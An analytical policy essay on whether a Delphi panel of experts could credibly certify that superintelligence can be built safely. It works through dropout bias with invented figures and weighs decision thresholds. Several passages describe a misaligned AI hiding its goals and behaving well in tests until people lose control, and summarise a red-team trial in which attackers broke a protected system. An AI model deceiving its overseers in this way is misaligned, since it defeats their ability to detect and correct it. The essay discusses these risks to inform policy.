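A government that wanted to lift a prohibition on superintelligence might publish a Delphi panel's finding that it can be built safely. Readers could use the same checks as for any other panel to get some idea of whether the experts really agreed. But these experts could agree sincerely and still have little evidence, and some of the pressures on them would be stronger than on a panel of doctors or bridge engineers.

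### Why even sincere agreement could be weak evidence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so organisers cannot check the panellists' judgement against past cases. Dalkey, by contrast, could look up the number of telephones in Africa after his students had guessed it. Organisers could score panellists on nearer questions, such as whether a particular model will pass a particular safety test next year. But someone who forecasts those well may be no better than the other panellists at judging a system far more capable than any human.

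The lesson might also come too late to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lays out the argument that the first lethal failure is final and that a system with the wrong goals hides them until people have lost control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, likewise expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

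Experience with weaker systems supports the panel's claim only if it also applies to superintelligence. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials of today's systems without a serious failure. This would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1% in more trials of the same kind, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A superintelligence is a different kind of system, so the panellists also need an argument that the result still applies, which no number of further trials of today's systems can provide.

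Developers hold most of the existing evidence, since they run many of the tests on their newest models and choose what to publish. If 120 panellists read the same company report, they share one source, and omitting a failed test from it would mislead them all. Anonymity doesn't help with this. Miller's imagined consensus on passive smoking, where tobacco companies had paid for every study, has the same weakness.

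The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft UK law by the campaign group ControlAI, would reduce this dependence on company summaries. Inspectors could demand access to a developer's system, test it without the developer watching, and forbid the developer to keep details of the test, so that it couldn't train the system to pass that particular test. But the draft lets the minister disclose only high-level conclusions, so most panellists would rely on a government summary instead. The draft appears to let the minister appoint some panellists as testers, but the others would still have to trust them.

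### Why panellists might hide their doubts

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their agreement would restrict. In a field that small, colleagues may identify a rationale's author from a favourite argument or an experiment that only one laboratory could have run. The panel needs detailed rationales to show what persuaded people, but more detail makes the panellists easier to identify. An editor could rewrite every rationale in the same plain style and ask its author to approve the result, but colleagues would still recognise an argument that everyone associates with one person.

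Panellists may also doubt a government's promise to keep their votes secret. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, states would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and gathering intelligence. An expert who knows that officials monitor her work may not trust that her vote is hidden from them.

Panelists' career interests could bias their answers in either direction. An engineer at a developer may lose her job if the prohibition stays, while a researcher funded to study the dangers may lose her grant if a panel declares them solved. Both have reason to hide doubts that an employer or funder might discover. Their interests can also affect which evidence they find convincing, in which case their agreement is sincere but weak evidence.

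Dissenters may even leave their companies before a panel begins. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* reports that an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the people building superintelligence think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. A panel recruited a month later from developers' current staff would not have included him, and its dropout figures would not have counted him. One resignation doesn't show how common such departures are, and Miotti is campaigning for a ban. Organisers could guard against the problem by also inviting people who have recently left.

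### Who would certify the consensus

Published proposals for a prohibition are vague about who would decide that a consensus exists. The Statement on Superintelligence names nobody. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that the conditions for lifting the international halt they propose may include "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods". (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) The proposal leaves the details open, including whose consensus would count. The United States and China would initially make up the executive council governing the agreement, so those two governments would probably make the final decision.

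Their other conditions include a research field that has spent years solving alignment problems. This condition would be a valuable addition because a panel could check the field's record against published work.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses the certifier in more detail. States could appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax their limits only with its approval. The council might forecast the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the limits. But a government could reject that forecast because it worried more about unemployment than the council did, or because it was more or less cautious overall. Finke expects governments to see the need for the council's approval as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to sign.

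The council could instead answer narrower questions, such as whether researchers have proved a bound on how often a system produces harmful output, or whether the system can withstand determined attackers. Finke describes a trial that tested resistance to attack. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers later ran a public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A Delphi panel meeting between the two trials could have agreed, sincerely and for good reasons, that the system was hard to break.

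Finke doesn't think any of these narrow conditions is sufficient alone, and recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions during a five-year agreement. The states would have to accept them, a requirement meant to prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict. If the states couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state that wanted the limits gone might therefore reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Past treaties offer little guidance, because none of the agreements Finke examined, which covered nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, has particular criteria for ending the agreement entirely.

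National bills are no clearer. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the UK Parliament in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called the bill the wrong approach, although more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the government to support it. ControlAI's draft has no clause on expert consensus and none for lifting the ban. Yet when Sobel argued for the bill in PoliticsHome, he cited Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI *yet*. Under that plan, somebody would have to decide when building it could be allowed.

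In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise an American bill that would create a federal agency with an advisory board of experts. Development of less advanced AI could resume once the agency had rules and a review process in place, but the summary includes no test for ending the ban on superintelligence.

Researchers could also organise the process themselves. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference, do so using lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The process would keep debate and uncertainty visible, with no expectation that researchers agree on everything.

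The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, would make developers satisfy independent scientists, as drug companies must, and in a debate hosted by Liron Shapira he specified that these scientists should have no conflict of interest. This is a good rule for a regulator's final decision, but on a Delphi panel it would exclude many of the people who have seen the evidence. Organisers could admit developers' staff, publish their answers separately from those of the independent members, and require the independent members to reach the threshold on their own.

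### A panel that reports 84%

Suppose 120 experts say whether they agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The organisers have set the threshold for consensus at 80%. In the first round, 72 agree and 48 disagree. By the last round, 30 people have left, including 24 of the 48 who disagreed. Among the 90 who stayed, the number who agree has risen from 66 to 76, and the organisers announce a consensus of 84%.

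| Who counts | Agree | Disagree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all 120 | 72 | 48 | 60% |
| First round, only the 90 who stayed | 66 | 24 | 73% |
| Last round, the 90 who stayed | 76 | 14 | 84% |
| Last round, with leavers at their first answers | 82 | 38 | 68% |

Half the dissenters left, but only one in twelve supporters did. Dropout explains more of the 24-point rise than changed answers do, though the split depends on the order of the calculation. If we remove the leavers first, dropout accounts for 13 points and changed answers for 11. If we count the ten net converts first, the split is 16 and 8.

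For the full panel to reach 80%, 96 of the 120 would have had to agree, including 20 of the 30 who left. Only six of those 30 had agreed at first, so at least 14 of the 24 dissenters who left would have had to change sides. That is conceivable, since a net ten of the 24 dissenters who stayed changed sides. If the dissenters who left had changed at the same rate, 92 of the 120 would have agreed, or 77%. The panel may have come close to a real consensus, but the organisers haven't shown that it reached one.

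Suppose the 90 remaining panelists vote again in private, and four of the ten net converts go back to disagreeing. Agreement falls to 72 of 90, or exactly 80%, so the panel still passes only if its rule is "at least 80%" rather than "more than 80%". Including the first answers of the panelists who left, agreement is 78 of 120, or 65%.

Four reversals out of ten suggest that some people changed their answers without changing their minds, but ten is a small sample. If the ten were a random sample of such converts, the true rate of reversal could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Some people also change their answers whenever they are asked again, so the organisers should check how many of the 66 original supporters switched in the same vote. The net gain of ten could also mean that 13 people joined the majority and three left it.

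The percentage also conceals how safe the experts think "safely" is. Suppose each of the 76 who agreed puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, and each of the 14 who disagreed puts it at 40%. The panel's average is then

(76 × 5 + 14 × 40) / 90 ≈ 10%

A panel could report 84% agreement that superintelligence is safe even though its members, on average, put the chance of disaster at one in ten. Organisers should ask members to estimate that chance as well as vote.

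### What different results support

Other panels will produce different patterns. Some of the requests below can be met only if the organisers used the randomised groups and fresh panels described earlier. If they didn't, we often won't know why the panel's answers moved.

| Result | What it supports | What to request next |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts agree in the first round and few leave | Agreement that the panel didn't create, though the experts may share a source or a bias | Each panellist's funding and main evidence |
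| Agreement rises mostly because dissenters leave | Little about what the original panel would conclude | Leavers' first answers, and a one-question vote sent to them |
| Answers move after panellists see only numbers, then revert in secret | Conformity pressure, or deference that people later forgot | What panellists remember of the group's result |
| Answers move after panellists see only reasons, and hold in secret | Genuine agreement | A fresh panel that reads the same reasons, and outside checks on the facts in them |
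| Developers' staff agree and independent experts don't | Better information or self-interest among the staff | The same access for the independent experts, then another vote |
| Experts agree that safe development is possible, but not that it will happen | Confidence in the methods but not in the people who would use them | Separate questions for each likely developer and set of rules |
| Two camps stay apart in every round | A stable disagreement | A report from each camp on what evidence would change its mind |

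The invented panel fits the second row best. The six panelists whose change of view lasted are worth investigating, because if the same argument persuaded all of them, outsiders can examine that argument.

The row on developers' staff is the hardest to interpret. An employee who has watched a safety method work for two years may know something that an outsider doesn't, but she may also own shares in the company. If the independent experts see her evidence and still disagree, her confidence is less likely to come from having better information.

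### Two ways of being wrong

For a government, lifting the prohibition because of a false consensus is a more worrying mistake than keeping it despite a real one, mainly because lifting it may be impossible to reverse. Scher and colleagues add that societies already take strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction.

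Keeping the prohibition also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their halt would give up useful AI capabilities, burden industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. The halt might also fail, and they foresee leaders having to weigh the danger that a covert project builds superintelligence anyway against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If a careful project waited while a reckless one went ahead in secret, the harm from rejecting a real consensus could also be irreversible.

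Time matters even without a covert project. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that must keep the danger below a ceiling and end before the developer loses its lead. In one case, safety research would need 35.5 months but the lead allows only 12, so no pause can meet both conditions. A worldwide ban that everyone obeyed would remove that deadline, but a ban with a few determined violators might not.

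Critics also worry that requiring proof of safety sets a test no technology could pass. thezvi quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who says he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said never to build superintelligence, but objects to "until proven safe" because he doesn't see how research could continue under it. thezvi, who signed the Statement, also doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the aim should be an acceptable level of risk. So the lack of proof is not a good reason to dismiss a panel's conclusion.

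A simple calculation shows how the two costs affect the decision. Let p be the probability that superintelligence would be unsafe, after taking the panel's result into account. Let C be the harm from building it if it is unsafe, and D the harm from continued delay if it is safe. Lifting the prohibition has the lower expected cost when

p < D / (C + D)

If C is ten times D, the government should accept up to a 9% chance that the experts are wrong. If C is a hundred times D, it should accept only about 1%. People will choose a larger C if they give great weight to future generations, and a larger D if they expect a covert project soon.

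Few panels could bring p down that far. Suppose an official starts at 50%. She thinks a panel would report consensus in 90% of cases where superintelligence is safe, and in 30% of cases where it isn't, because of shared evidence and pressure. After the panel reports consensus, her p is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%

To get p down to 1%, the panel would have to report a false consensus in fewer than one in a hundred unsafe cases. Nobody can measure that rate without past cases, and a rate that low is hard to believe when the experts rely on the developers' own reports. At that level of caution, a Delphi panel shouldn't be enough to lift the prohibition without another kind of evidence, such as a proof about the system's behaviour or adversarial testing by outsiders.

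The argument for delay is stronger when the delay is short. A government that rejects a doubtful report can say what was missing and convene another panel a year later, so a wrong rejection causes a delay of about a year. If the government never says what would satisfy it, Ball's complaint is justified.

### Whether a minority should block a "broad" consensus

Nearly a third of the experts on the invented panel disagreed (38 of 120, including those who left), so few people would call the agreement broad. A panel is harder to judge if nobody leaves but 18 of the 120 still disagree after reading every argument and repeat their answer in secret. Agreement is then 85%, but the dissenters have explained themselves well.

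The best reason to let dissenting panelists block the finding is that one sound objection can defeat a claim of safety, however many people accept it. Calling a system safe means that none of the ways it could cause a catastrophe is likely. If 102 engineers find nothing wrong with a bridge and 18 have seen a crack in a main cable, nobody should settle the matter by voting. Large majorities of experts can be wrong, as most doctors were when they were sure that acid caused ulcers.

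But giving every dissenter a veto would require unanimity rather than "broad" consensus. If each of 120 experts independently had a 5% chance of disagreeing, the chance of at least one dissenter would be 99.8%. Finke also warns that someone might spend money to keep an agreement in force after AI development had become safe. A veto would let that person do so with only one ally on the panel.

A better rule would let an unanswered objection block the finding, regardless of how many people hold it. The dissenters would have to explain how the harm would happen and what evidence would change their minds, and the majority would reply in writing. New experts with no financial interest in the outcome would then read the exchange without knowing how many people had taken each side. If a sizeable share of them, perhaps a fifth, thought the objection unanswered, the panel would have to delay the finding.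 That threshold is arbitrary, so the organisers would need to register it before the panel began.

This rule has to allow for the objection that a dangerous system would behave well until nobody could stop it. Good behaviour in tests cannot answer that objection, but the people who raise it can name evidence that would count, such as a proof that covers the system's behaviour, or a way of reading its goals that hostile testers have tried and failed to fool. Such evidence may be decades away, and the objection should block the finding until it exists.

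Some people think nobody should ever build superintelligence, even if it were safe. Their view deserves consideration, but it isn't an objection to the panel's finding that superintelligence can be built safely. They can make their case under the Statement's separate condition of public buy-in.
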